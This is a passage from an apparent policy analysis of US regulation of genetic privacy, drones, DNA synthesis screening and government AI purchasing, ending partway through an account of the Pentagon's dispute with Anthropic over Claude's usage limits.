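### A law against genetic discrimination

Even a genetic test that works perfectly gives a company information that could be used against the customer. Congress addressed part of this risk with the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act (GINA) of 2008, which passed the House by 414 votes to 1, thirteen years after the first such bill was introduced. GINA bans health insurers from using genetic information to decide whom to cover or what to charge. It also bans employers with 15 or more staff from requesting the information or using it to hire, fire or promote.

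GINA can be enforced within those limits. In 2015 a jury in Georgia awarded $2.2 million, later reduced under a legal cap, to two warehouse workers whose employer had tested their DNA to find out who was leaving faeces around the building. The employer argued that the test revealed nothing about disease, but the judge applied the statute's plain definition of a genetic test, so nobody had to stretch an older law to cover the case.

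GINA does not cover life, disability or long-term care insurance. Insurers argue that people who learn of a high risk will buy large policies at ordinary prices, which would raise the cost for everyone else. In most states, a woman who learns that she carries a dangerous BRCA variant keeps her health insurance on the same terms, but a life insurer may ask about the result and turn her down. Florida closed this gap in 2020. Canada went further in 2017, making it a crime to demand a genetic test or its results as a condition of any contract.

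GINA also doesn't require companies to keep genetic data safe. The FTC has used Section 5 for that. In 2023, 1Health.io, which sold DNA-based health reports under the name Vitagene, paid $75,000 to settle with the FTC. It had left nearly 2,400 reports in online storage that anyone could open. It had also rewritten its privacy policy to allow wider sharing and applied the new terms to people who had already sent in their DNA, which the FTC called unfair. Later that year, CRI Genetics paid $700,000 to settle with the FTC and California over false claims about the accuracy of its ancestry tests.

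### The breach and the bankruptcy

Between April and September 2023 a hacker tried passwords stolen from other websites on 23andMe accounts and got into more than 18,000 of them, according to DLA Piper's *Compliance recommendations from Privacy Commissioners’ report on 23andMe data breach* (2025). Many customers had switched on a feature that showed their profiles to genetic relatives, so each account exposed many other people. 23andMe put the total at about 6.9 million. Someone then offered lists of customers with Ashkenazi Jewish or Chinese ancestry for sale online.

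The British and Canadian privacy regulators jointly investigated 23andMe and found its security inadequate. Canada's commissioner had no power to fine the company. The British regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), fined it £2.31 million over the exposure of data from 155,592 people in the UK, or about £15 per person (ICO, *23andMe fined £2.31 million for failing to protect UK users’ genetic data*, 2025).

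By then 23andMe was bankrupt. Investors had valued it at about $6 billion in 2021, but few customers needed a second DNA test, and in March 2025 it sought protection from its creditors in a Missouri court. Its most valuable asset was the genetic data of more than 13 million customers. The federal health privacy law did not apply, because it mainly covers doctors, hospitals and insurers. The company's privacy policy had told customers that their data might be transferred in a bankruptcy.

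State attorneys general could at least tell customers how to delete their data, and several published instructions. The instructions sent a rush of people to 23andMe's website, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bankrupt 23andMe’s DNA Data Gets Sale Nod as Concerns Linger*. By June about 1.9 million people had asked the company to delete their data. Deletion cannot recall data that researchers have already used, and much of a person's DNA can still be inferred from a sibling whose data remains. The FTC's chairman told the Justice Department officials who supervise bankruptcies in a letter that any buyer should have to keep 23andMe's privacy promises.

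In June, 27 states and the District of Columbia sued to stop any sale without customers' consent, according to Newser's *Sale of 23andMe Will Go Forward*. Anne Wojcicki, 23andMe's co-founder and former chief executive, then won the auction with a $305 million bid through a new non-profit, TTAM Research Institute, beating the drug company Regeneron. TTAM promised to keep the existing privacy policies, including customers' rights to delete their data and opt out of research, and to email all customers at least two business days before the sale closed. Most of the states dropped their objections. California, Kentucky, Tennessee, Texas and Utah kept theirs, arguing that their genetic privacy laws required every customer's active consent, according to MedTech Dive.

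Judge Brian Walsh approved the sale on 27 June. He called selling genetic data "a scary proposition" but noted that lawmakers had not banned it, according to OPB's *Judge OKs sale of 23andMe to a nonprofit led by its founder* (2025). The states' pressure probably helped secure TTAM's promises, but customers who wanted more protection had to delete their data themselves. Customers were also lucky that Wojcicki led the buyer, since another bidder might not have had her reasons to keep the old policies.

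The breach victims had to claim their money from the same bankruptcy. In November 2025 Walsh approved a plan with up to $62 million for them, according to Bloomberg Law's *23andMe Nets Approval for Bankruptcy Plan With Data Breach Deals* (2025). Much of that money was available only because the data had been sold. The full $62 million comes to about $9 for each person exposed, though only a small share filed claims.

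### Genomic data as a security risk

American national security officials were meanwhile worried about foreign buyers, because a foreign government could use large genetic databases to identify people, find ways to pressure them or gain an advantage in biotechnology. The Justice Department's rule on bulk data took effect on 8 April 2025, two weeks after 23andMe filed for bankruptcy. It is based on a 1977 emergency-powers law that presidents mostly use for economic sanctions. The rule bars Americans from knowingly entering deals that give China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela, or companies and people under their control, access to genomic data on more than 100 Americans. For ordinary health records, the threshold is 10,000 people.

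The rule covers remote access to data as well as copies sent abroad, and it applies even to anonymised and encrypted records. It would have stopped 23andMe from selling its database to a Chinese company, but it did not restrict a sale to an American one, whatever the buyer planned to do with the data.

Congress added a procurement condition through the BIOSECURE Act, part of the annual defence bill that President Trump signed on 18 December 2025. The Act bars federal agencies from buying equipment or services from "biotechnology companies of concern", and from funding contractors or grant recipients who use such equipment or services in the funded work. Earlier drafts named particular Chinese firms, including the DNA-sequencing company BGI. The final text instead draws on a Pentagon list of Chinese military companies, which has included BGI, and lets the White House budget office add others.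 That office has until 18 December 2026 to publish its first list, and officials must then rewrite federal contracting rules, so the bans will not affect most suppliers before 2027. Private laboratories that take no federal money can still use the listed companies' equipment.

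## Drones

With few exceptions, nobody may fly an aircraft in the United States without federal permission. Under the Federal Aviation Act of 1958, the pilot must be certified, the aircraft must be registered and certified fit to fly, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can ground either. Congress was thinking of aeroplanes, but it defined an aircraft as any contrivance "now known or hereafter invented" for flight. When cheap drones with cameras went on sale around 2010, the FAA already had strong powers to control flying in advance, and these seemed to cover drones.

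The FAA had barely used those powers on small model aircraft. In 1981 it published voluntary advice asking hobbyists to stay below 400 feet and keep clear of other aircraft and populated areas. In 2007 it said the advice covered only hobbyists and that anyone flying a drone for business needed its authorisation. It never turned either document into a regulation, so a drone pilot who ignored them had not clearly broken any law.

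### The Pirker case

In October 2011 Raphael Pirker flew a small foam aircraft around the University of Virginia to shoot aerial footage for a paying client. According to the FAA, he flew it at heights from 10 to 1,500 feet, through a tunnel with moving traffic, within about 100 feet of an active heliport, and straight at a person on a pavement, who had to dodge it. The FAA had no drone regulation to charge him under, so in June 2013 it fined him $10,000 under a general rule against operating an aircraft in a "careless or reckless manner".

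Pirker argued that the rule did not apply because he had been flying a model aircraft. In March 2014 Patrick Geraghty, an administrative law judge, agreed and dismissed the case. He reasoned that the FAA had always treated models as a separate class, and that under its new theory it could prosecute someone for throwing a paper aeroplane.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which hears appeals over FAA penalties, reversed that decision in November 2014. *Huerta v. Pirker* (2014) rests mainly on the definitions in the statute and the FAA's regulations, which do not distinguish crewed from uncrewed aircraft or models from full-sized ones. The Board conceded that the definitions were "as broad as they are clear". It held that the FAA could choose not to prosecute model flyers without changing what the law covered. The Board sent the case back for a hearing on whether Pirker had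 been reckless, but he settled for $1,100 in January 2015 without admitting that he had, so that question was never decided.

The FAA's leniency towards hobbyists did not hurt it in this case, although decades of leniency towards laboratories later hurt the FDA in court. This is probably because a drone fits the word "aircraft" much more easily than a laboratory's work fits the word "device". The ruling also strengthened the FAA's position against businesses, because a company needed the agency's permission to fly a drone if drones were aircraft. From September 2014 the FAA granted exemptions one at a time, starting with film companies, and it had approved more than 5,000 by the time a general rule took effect in August 2016.

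### Registering hobbyists

Congress had meanwhile restricted the FAA's power over hobbyists. Section 336 of the FAA Modernization and Reform Act of 2012 barred the agency from issuing "any rule or regulation regarding a model aircraft" if the owner met certain conditions. The owner had to fly purely for recreation, follow the safety guidelines of a national hobbyists' organisation, give way to crewed aircraft, and warn any airport within five miles. The model generally could not weigh more than 55 pounds. The FAA could still punish anyone who endangered other aircraft.

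Drones soon appeared near airports and over stadiums, and in January 2015 one crashed on the White House grounds. That December the FAA required owners of drones weighing between 0.55 and 55 pounds to register, pay $5 and mark the aircraft with a registration number, so that investigators could trace a drone to its owner after an accident. Owners who failed to register could face up to three years in prison (Tidgren 2017, *Federal Court of Appeals Vacates Registration Requirement for Model Aircraft*). By the time the rule reached a court, hobbyists accounted for 764,830 of the 836,577 registrations.

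John Taylor, a hobbyist from Washington, DC, challenged the rule without a lawyer. The FAA argued that the law had always required every aircraft to be registered, and that it had only stopped exempting model aircraft. In *Taylor v. Huerta* (May 2017), a federal appeals court held that section 336 prohibited the registration requirement as a new rule, because it imposed duties and penalties on people who previously had none. Judge Brett Kavanaugh wrote, "Statutory interpretation does not get much simpler." Spivak and Deeks (2017), in *DC Circuit Shoots Down Drone Regulations*, thought the case was closer than he suggested, because Congress had left the FAA its power to act against dangerous flying, but they agreed that the court was probably right.

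Congress restored registration seven months later, in the annual defence bill. In October 2018 it repealed section 336, and recreational flyers must now pass a safety test as well as register. Congress can evidently fix a gap in an old statute quickly when the fix is a few lines long and can be added to a must-pass bill already in progress. Congress had itself created this gap in 2012, to protect a hobby that then consisted largely of club members flying model planes.

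### What commercial pilots must do

Part 107, the FAA's rule for commercial drones, took effect in August 2016 and covers drones under 55 pounds. The pilot must be at least 16, pass a written test and a security check, and register each drone. The FAA's *Summary of Small Unmanned Aircraft Rule (Part 107)* (2016) lists the main limits on flying: drones may fly no higher than 400 feet above the ground or a nearby structure and no faster than 100 miles per hour, must stay within sight of the pilot or an observer working with the pilot, and must give way to other aircraft. The original rule also banned flying at night or over bystanders, but the FAA has allowed both under set conditions since 2021.

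These limits address the danger of a drone hitting a crewed aircraft or falling on somebody. They control the pilot and the airspace far more than the drone itself. An airliner's design has to pass years of tests, but the FAA requires no certificate of airworthiness for a small drone, only a check by the pilot before take-off. This was sensible because a small drone can seldom kill more than a few people, and it let businesses fly without asking for individual exemptions.

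Taylor also challenged Part 107, arguing that the FAA had no authority over any recreational model, and lost. In *Taylor v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2018), the D.C. Circuit interpreted the law without deferring to the agency. It relied on another section of the 2012 Act, which told the government to set safety requirements for drones, and declined to decide whether the older aviation law would have been enough. The 1958 definition had been enough to bring Pirker's flight under a general ban, but the detailed rule that replaced case-by-case permission rested on newer wording that Congress had written for drones.

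A police officer who sees a drone over a stadium cannot read its registration number from the ground. Remote ID, a rule the FAA began enforcing in March 2024, requires registered drones to broadcast an identifying number and their location by radio, such as Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. According to the FAA's *Remote Identification of Drones*, a drone built with the feature also broadcasts the position of the controls, while an older drone with an add-on module broadcasts its take-off point. Drones with neither can fly only in designated areas. Anyone nearby can receive the signal, but only the FAA and law enforcement can match it to the owner's registration. The rule helps to find careless pilots, but someone planning an attack can build a drone that broadcasts nothing.

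Careless pilots remain a danger. In January 2025 a man flew a drone towards a wildfire in Los Angeles to look at the damage, lost sight of it more than a mile away, and hit a firefighting plane. The crew landed safely with a hole in the wing, and the man pleaded guilty to unsafe operation. His flight was already prohibited by the rule that pilots must keep their drones in sight. Permission requirements reduce the number of dangerous flights and make them easier to punish, but the FAA cannot physically stop anyone from taking off.

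### Flights beyond the pilot's sight

The sight rule also blocks the most valuable commercial uses. A company that wants to inspect a long power line or deliver parcels across a city needs a waiver, and to get one it must show that its plan is as safe as following the rule. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* notes that the area to inspect after a disaster can stretch for dozens of miles.

In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, which would let companies routinely fly drones beyond the operator's line of sight. The hardest question has been which aircraft must yield. Drones must currently yield to every other aircraft. Under the proposal, a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position electronically would in some circumstances have to yield to a drone, except near airports, in busy controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas. This would help drone companies, because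 avoiding an aircraft is much easier when it broadcasts its position. But an old crop duster may not have the equipment to do so, and its pilot can hardly yield to a small drone that is almost invisible from the cockpit. The FAA reopened public comment on this part of the proposal in January 2026, and government auditors later found gaps in the agency's planning for collisions.

President Trump had ordered the FAA to finish the rule by 1 February 2026, but it missed that date. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the final version went to the White House for review on 10 July and was still there on 3 December, four days before a deadline set by Congress. Meanwhile, the flights remain illegal without a waiver, so the delay mainly hurts the companies and their customers.

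### Neighbours and cities

The FAA regulates flying, but according to its fact sheet on Part 107, it does not regulate how drones gather data on people. A homeowner who finds a camera drone hovering outside a bedroom window has to rely on state law. Many states have extended their voyeurism and harassment laws to drones. Spivak and Deeks counted twelve drone laws passed in nine states in the first five months of 2017, including an Indiana law against using drones for harassment or sex offences.

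Trespass law helps less because courts have not settled exactly how high a landowner's rights reach. In *United States v. Causby* (1946), a case about military flights over a chicken farm, the Supreme Court held that a landowner owns at least as much of the air above the land as he can occupy or use. Most drones fly between the rooftops and 400 feet, where it is unclear how that test applies.

Newton, a city near Boston, passed an ordinance that required drone owners to register with the city. It also banned flights below 400 feet over private land without the owner's permission and over public land without the city's. Michael Singer, a resident with an FAA drone certificate, sued, and in *Singer v. Newton* (2017) a federal judge struck down those provisions, along with the city's own rule that pilots keep their drones in sight. Because the FAA already kept drones below 400 feet, Newton's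 altitude rule came close to banning them from the city. Newton wanted to protect its residents' privacy, but it did so by controlling airspace, which is the FAA's job. Courts are less likely to strike down state and city laws that punish what a pilot does with a drone, such as filming through a window.

### Chinese drones

The remaining rules concern who makes the drones. DJI, based in Shenzhen, is the world's largest drone maker and sells more than half of the commercial drones in the United States, according to Xinhua's *DJI welcomes U.S. court order to review its "military company" designation* (2026). American officials worry that DJI's drones could send footage and location data to the Chinese government, or stop working in a crisis.

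The first restrictions on Chinese drones were procurement conditions. The defence act for 2020 barred the Pentagon from buying or operating them, the act for 2023 widened the ban, and the American Security Drone Act, part of the defence act for 2024, extended it to the whole federal government. Since December 2025, recipients of federal grants have also been barred from spending that money on Chinese drones, so a police department can still fly a DJI drone, but not with federal funds. The Pentagon keeps a "Blue" list of approved drones, which have to pass security checks that include attempts to hack them. These procurement rules match the risk well because the government is protecting its own data and can test what it buys.

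Two other measures against DJI had little to do with drone safety in America. In December 2020 the Commerce Department put DJI on its Entity List, the list of foreign organisations to which Americans may not send controlled goods without a licence, for helping the Chinese government with surveillance that abused human rights. The listing restricted DJI's access to American parts, but DJI could still sell drones to Americans. In October 2022 the Pentagon added DJI to the list of alleged Chinese military companies that the BIOSECURE Act now draws on. The Pentagon may not contract with companies on that list. (The Pentagon later used another purchasing power, a supply-chain designation, against the American AI company Anthropic.) DJI sued, and in August 2026 an appeals court found no public explanation of why the Pentagon believed DJI contributes to China's defence industry, as Godoy and Freifeld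 (2026) report in *Chinese drone maker DJI gets fresh chance to escape Pentagon's blacklist*. A lower court must now decide whether the classified evidence is enough.

The broadest restriction came from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the radio and telecoms regulator. Most electronic devices that emit radio signals need its approval before anyone can import or sell them, mainly to prevent interference between devices. A law signed in 2020 added a security test, aimed at telecoms equipment from companies such as Huawei. Once a national security agency finds that a product poses an unacceptable risk, the FCC must put it on a "Covered List" and cannot approve new models. In the defence act for 2025, Congress gave the security agencies a year to review DJI and Autel, another Chinese drone maker. On 22 December 2025, after a finding by an interagency panel, the FCC listed every foreign-made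 drone and critical drone component.

The panel's stated reasons included spying, data theft, attacks and the harm that reliance on foreign drones does to American manufacturers. The details of the ban fit the manufacturing goal better than the security one. Models that the FCC had already approved can still be sold and flown, so the listing does little about DJI drones already in use. The FCC has also waived its rules so that existing drones can receive software updates until at least 2029. Drones on the Blue list are temporarily exempt. In a memo published with the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Exemption of Certain Uncrewed Aircraft* (2026), the Pentagon judged these drones secure but limited the exemption to a year so that it could reassess whether importing them threatened the domestic industry.

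The FCC has since extended that exemption to January 2028, along with one for drones assembled in the United States with mostly American parts, and has exempted simple toy drones without cameras. A company that wants approval for any other foreign drone must submit a plan with a timeline for making it in the United States, and the approval lasts only as long as the company follows the plan, according to Steptoe's *FCC Adds Drones to the Covered List*. In July 2026 the FCC proposed a further import ban, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *FCC Widens Drone Crackdown*. These measures do not reduce the risk of a drone hitting a plane.

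### An agency that could already forbid flight

The FAA wrote the safety rules, and they worked as well as they did because the agency already had a statute broad enough to cover a new kind of flying machine, inspectors and lawyers who knew aviation, and the power to withhold permission. It took almost five years after Pirker's flight to produce a general rule for commercial drones. Meanwhile, most businesses that wanted to fly legally had to wait or apply for an exemption, which gave them a strong reason to press for a workable rule.

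No American agency inherited a comparable power over AI models. The FAA could refuse to certify an airliner that relied on one, and the FDA could refuse to clear a medical device that did, but no older statute requires the developer of a general-purpose model to get permission before releasing it in the United States. Developers can therefore keep releasing frontier models while regulators and legislators work out how to govern them, whereas flying a drone out of sight stays illegal without a waiver until new rules are made.

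## Genetic engineering and DNA made to order

When biologists learned to move genes between species in the early 1970s, no American agency had the power to stop them, and biologists themselves were the first to ask for limits. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after colleagues asked what would happen if the bacterium escaped. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking laboratories everywhere to hold off on certain experiments until someone had assessed the risks.

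In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre on the California coast to decide how to resume genetic engineering research. They agreed that most of the work could go ahead if the precautions matched the danger. Riskier experiments would need sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. Lawyers at the meeting pointed out that ordinary liability law already applied, so an infected laboratory worker could sue.

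### Guidelines attached to grants

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of biomedical research, turned the Asilomar recommendations into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of laboratory containment and banned a few kinds of experiment, including releasing engineered organisms into the environment. The NIH had no power to regulate laboratories in general, so it made compliance a condition of its grants.

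That condition reached nearly everyone who could do the work in 1976, because they depended on public money. In 1980 Martin Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried an unapproved genetic treatment on two patients, one in Israel and one in Italy. American law had little power over what he did there, but he was an NIH grantee and lost several grants.

The NIH's guidelines covered companies only if they volunteered. Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills in 1977 and 1978 to cover everyone, but none passed. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, halted the riskier experiments in 1976, and in 1977 it passed a law requiring every laboratory in the city, public or private, to follow the guidelines.

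The feared escapes did not happen, and the NIH began relaxing the guidelines in 1978. This is a good argument for a funding condition, because an agency could loosen it as the evidence came in. If Congress had passed a statute in 1977, restrictions based on that year's fears might have stayed in law for decades.

### Three agencies and no new law

The weakness appeared when researchers wanted to test engineered organisms outdoors. In 1983 the NIH approved a plan by Berkeley scientists to spray potato plants with bacteria altered to reduce frost damage. Campaigners sued, and a federal judge blocked the test because the NIH had not properly studied its environmental effects. Advanced Genetic Sciences, a company that did not need the NIH's money, was planning a similar test on strawberries. The EPA claimed authority over that test by treating the bacteria as a pesticide. The agency then fined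 the company for having already injected the bacteria into trees on its roof.

In June 1986 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) set out a general version of this approach, the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology. Officials thought genetic engineering was not inherently dangerous, so agencies should judge each product by its use, under existing laws. The Department of Agriculture regulated plants that might harm other plants, the EPA regulated pesticides and industrial microbes, and the FDA regulated food and drugs. Congress passed no new statute and created no new agency.

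The gaps came from the old definitions. The Department of Agriculture could regulate an engineered plant only if it might be a "plant pest". For years nearly every engineered crop qualified because developers inserted the new genes using a bacterium that causes plant disease. In 2011 Scotts, a lawn-care company, made a weedkiller-resistant grass without any material from a pest, and the department concluded that it could not regulate the grass. The department rewrote its rules in 2020, but a federal judge struck down the new rules in December 2024, which revived the plant-pest test.

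Animals fitted existing rules even less well. The FDA treated the DNA inserted into a fast-growing salmon as a veterinary drug and took about twenty years to approve it. Yet it declined to regulate a fluorescent aquarium fish, which went on sale in the United States around the end of 2003 without anyone reviewing it. Since 1992, the FDA has relied on developers of engineered food crops to consult it voluntarily. Most do, because food companies are reluctant to buy a crop that the agency has not looked at.

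Split authority also led to crops being approved for some uses but not others. In 1998 the EPA approved an insect-resistant maize called StarLink for animal feed only, because it could not rule out that people might be allergic to it. By 2000 the maize was in taco shells. The EPA should have foreseen this, because grain from different farms mixes in the same silos. The recalls and lawsuits cost the maker and the food industry heavily, but investigators never confirmed an allergic reaction.

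### Why suppliers check orders

None of the three agencies was responsible for DNA itself, which was a laboratory supply. By the 2000s a researcher could type a genetic sequence into a company's website and receive the DNA by post. In 2002 scientists at the State University of New York at Stony Brook showed that synthetic DNA could be used to make live poliovirus without any natural virus to start from.

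Governments had mostly controlled dangerous viruses by controlling samples. American law requires authorisation to hold the pathogens on an official list, along with some of their genomes. That works less well if somebody can order the DNA to make a virus. Lessig asks whether the fact a law's drafters took for granted still holds. Here they assumed that getting a virus meant getting a sample, and that is fairly clearly no longer true. A company that makes DNA to order can restore some of the control by comparing each order with known dangerous sequences and checking that the customer has a legitimate reason to want it.

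Congress responded to part of the problem in 2004 with a dedicated law making it a crime, punishable by 25 years to life in prison, to make the smallpox virus without permission. The law defined the virus so broadly that it arguably covered the harmless relative used in the vaccine. Two years later a federal advisory board recommended repealing the law, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). DNA suppliers had also worried that filling an ordinary order could make them accomplices to a serious crime.

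Some suppliers were already screening voluntarily. In 2006 a *Guardian* reporter used an invented company name to have a small, harmless piece of smallpox DNA delivered to a London house, which embarrassed the suppliers that did not screen. The industry formed associations, partly to prevent an accident and partly to head off badly designed laws. In 2009 two large manufacturers proposed a cheaper method that left out human reviewers. Critics said it would catch less than the checks many firms already ran, and the manufacturers withdrew it within months. That November five companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agreed to screen both orders and customers.

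### From advice to a condition of funding

The advisory board recommended in 2006 that the government mandate common screening standards and require grantees to buy only from suppliers that followed them. Officials chose voluntary guidance instead, which the Department of Health and Human Services published in October 2010. They reasoned that guidance would be easier to update than a law and would not need a regulator. They took thirteen years to publish a revision, and in that time the technology became much cheaper and the original guidance went out of date.

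The funding condition finally came in 2024, through a policy on AI. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI directed officials to address the risk that AI models could help people design dangerous organisms, which led to OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024). Under the framework, researchers with federal life sciences grants would have to buy nucleic acids (DNA and RNA) from suppliers that screened, although suppliers could attest to their own screening.

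President Trump revoked the AI order in January 2025, which left the framework's status in doubt. In May he signed an order on biological research that gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework, but they took 18 months. Mehta and Hopkins (2026) point out in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that both administrations wanted stronger screening, so the delay had little to do with disagreement over the goal.

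The replacement, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, came out on 5 November 2026. Its main improvement is that the government will now check the screening services. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement laboratory, will set standards and verify the services, and that the health department will publish a list of approved suppliers. Suppliers must also verify customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. New desktop machines that make DNA inside a laboratory must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised.

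The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the penalties for violating the policy. A researcher can lose funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole university. The False Claims Act also applies. If NIST gets the money to do its part, the policy will take full effect in October 2027, almost 21 years after the advisory board's recommendation.

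### Whom the condition misses

The policy binds recipients of federal life sciences funding and, through them, the suppliers that want their business. It does not bind privately funded laboratories, companies without such grants, or individuals paying for themselves, and a supplier that sells only to these customers does not have to screen anything. It covers foreign buyers only if they receive American grants. It also does not cover desktop machines already in laboratories, which manufacturers may offer to buy back but do not have to, as 王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*.

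Mehta and Hopkins cite an estimate that the federal government funds about 75 per cent of American life sciences research, which would leave about a quarter outside the policy. That estimate looks high, since drug companies spend more on research than the NIH does. Even an accurate figure would be a poor measure of the remaining risk, because a would-be attacker can choose where to buy. Many suppliers screen every customer, and Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, hopes the policy will push more to do so. A condition on grants no longer covers nearly everyone who could do the dangerous work, as it did in 1976.

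Screening can also fail where it exists. Esvelt's laboratory tested suppliers by placing disguised orders for fragments of the virus that caused the 1918 influenza pandemic, and 36 of 38 filled them. Esvelt stresses in *It shouldn’t be easy to buy synthetic DNA fragments* that even companies that check for hazardous sequences sent the material. Making a working virus from fragments takes skills that most people lack. Still, the test is strong evidence that voluntary screening was missing orders it was meant to catch. It also suggests that requiring every company to screen would achieve little unless somebody tested whether the screening worked.

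### The bills to cover everyone

In January 2026, Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, proposed to close the gap. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) would give the Commerce Department a year to write screening rules for anyone who sells people in the United States made-to-order DNA or the machines that make it. Auditors would test suppliers at random with mock suspicious orders. The department would have to review its rules at least every two years, and it could exempt plainly harmless products and speed up orders from established universities.

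The European Commission had made a similar proposal in December 2025, as part of a wider Biotech Act. Britain has published only voluntary guidance, and a New Zealand bill with a screening requirement has stalled over its provisions on genetically modified organisms.

| Measure | Who must comply | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US guidance, 2010 and 2023 | Nobody | None | New policy will supersede parts of it |
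| US national policy, 2026 | Federal life sciences grantees; suppliers that sell to them | Loss of funding, with up to five years' exclusion | Full effect in October 2027 |
| Cotton–Klobuchar bill | All suppliers to people in the United States | $500,000 for an individual, $750,000 for an organisation | In Senate committee |
| EU Biotech Act | All businesses making or selling synthetic DNA in the EU | 5 per cent of annual global revenue | Proposal, with adoption expected in 2027 |

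Competition is probably the best argument for a universal rule. A company that screens pays for software and expert reviewers, and a rival that does not can undercut it. This helps explain why large American manufacturers want the law. In June 2026 they signed an open letter for mandatory screening alongside Nobel laureates and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), published by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that helped organise the letter. Supporting the rule was easy for the AI companies, since it would put a check between their models' answers and a physical virus, and another industry would pay for it.

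Large firms' support is also a reason for caution. Mehta and Hopkins, who favour a mandate, warn that it could entrench big suppliers, which can absorb the cost more easily. They also warn that rules based on lists of known sequences may go out of date as AI tools design new ones, and that a mandate without reliable tests would add paperwork without improving security. The 2026 policy partly addresses these concerns by having NIST build the tests first.

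Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins, welcomed the 2010 guidance because it was cheap and adaptable, and urged officials to resist calls for anything stricter. She now thinks screening is necessary but only one tool among many, since there are other ways to obtain or alter a pathogen, and she wants more spending on vaccines and hospitals. Those other routes justify additional measures, but they are a weak reason to leave some suppliers' orders unscreened. The case for flexibility also looks weaker now, because officials took thirteen years to update guidance that nobody had to follow. A statute requiring review every two years might well adapt faster.

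Congress has so far moved furthest on the mildest option, a bill to support voluntary standards. It went from the House to the Senate in July 2026, according to BillTrack50. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 3029, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* recommends it as biosecurity "without regulation". The Cotton–Klobuchar bill remains with the Senate Commerce Committee, and a House bill on the same subject, introduced on 31 August, is with the Energy and Commerce Committee. Both lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative is asking their sponsors to merge them into one bill for the next Congress.

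## Government purchasing: the Pentagon and Anthropic

Without a new statute, the government can attach conditions to its purchases of AI models, much as it now attaches DNA-screening rules to some research grants. A contract could require a developer to test each new model for dangerous abilities, protect the model's weights from theft, and report serious incidents within days.

The Pentagon spent 18 months vetting Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, before clearing it for top-secret work, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Claude also passed the highest level of the federal security review for cloud services. Before the military uses a new version, the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test it on prompts that resemble the real work. These checks mainly protect the buyer. The Pentagon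 learns whether Claude can analyse intelligence reliably, but learns much less about whether a stranger could use a public model to attack a hospital.

### What federal contracts require

The White House budget office sets AI purchasing policy for civilian agencies. Under President Biden, it issued a memo in 2024 that concentrated on risks to people's rights and safety. Under President Trump, it replaced that memo in April 2025 with one of two memos meant to speed up the use of AI. Agencies must still test "high-impact" systems, such as software that helps decide who gets a benefit, before relying on them. Contracts must also bar suppliers from training their public models on the government's private data without consent. In December 2025, the office issued another memo requiring agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, to carry out Trump's order against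 "woke AI". None of Trump's three memos requires a developer to test whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon.

In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies use, proposed a standard clause for AI suppliers. Suppliers would have to report security incidents and let the government use their models for any lawful purpose. A model could not refuse an agency's request because of the supplier's own policies. The clause would therefore add a safety duty but take away some of a developer's power to set safety limits.

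Congress came closer to a frontier safety requirement in the defence act that Trump signed in December 2025. It told the Pentagon to write standards for protecting the AI it buys, including model weights, from theft and tampering, and to put them into its contracts. If the Pentagon enforces them strictly, spies will find it harder to copy a frontier model, but only from companies that sell to the military.

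### Two limits on Claude

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its ordinary ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see what the military typed into Claude and had no technical way to enforce the bans, so the bans were only contractual promises.

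That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two bans. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every AI contract. At a meeting on 24 February he gave Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, three days to agree, and said the Pentagon would otherwise label the company a supply-chain risk. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on essential supplies, to make Anthropic provide Claude without the limits.

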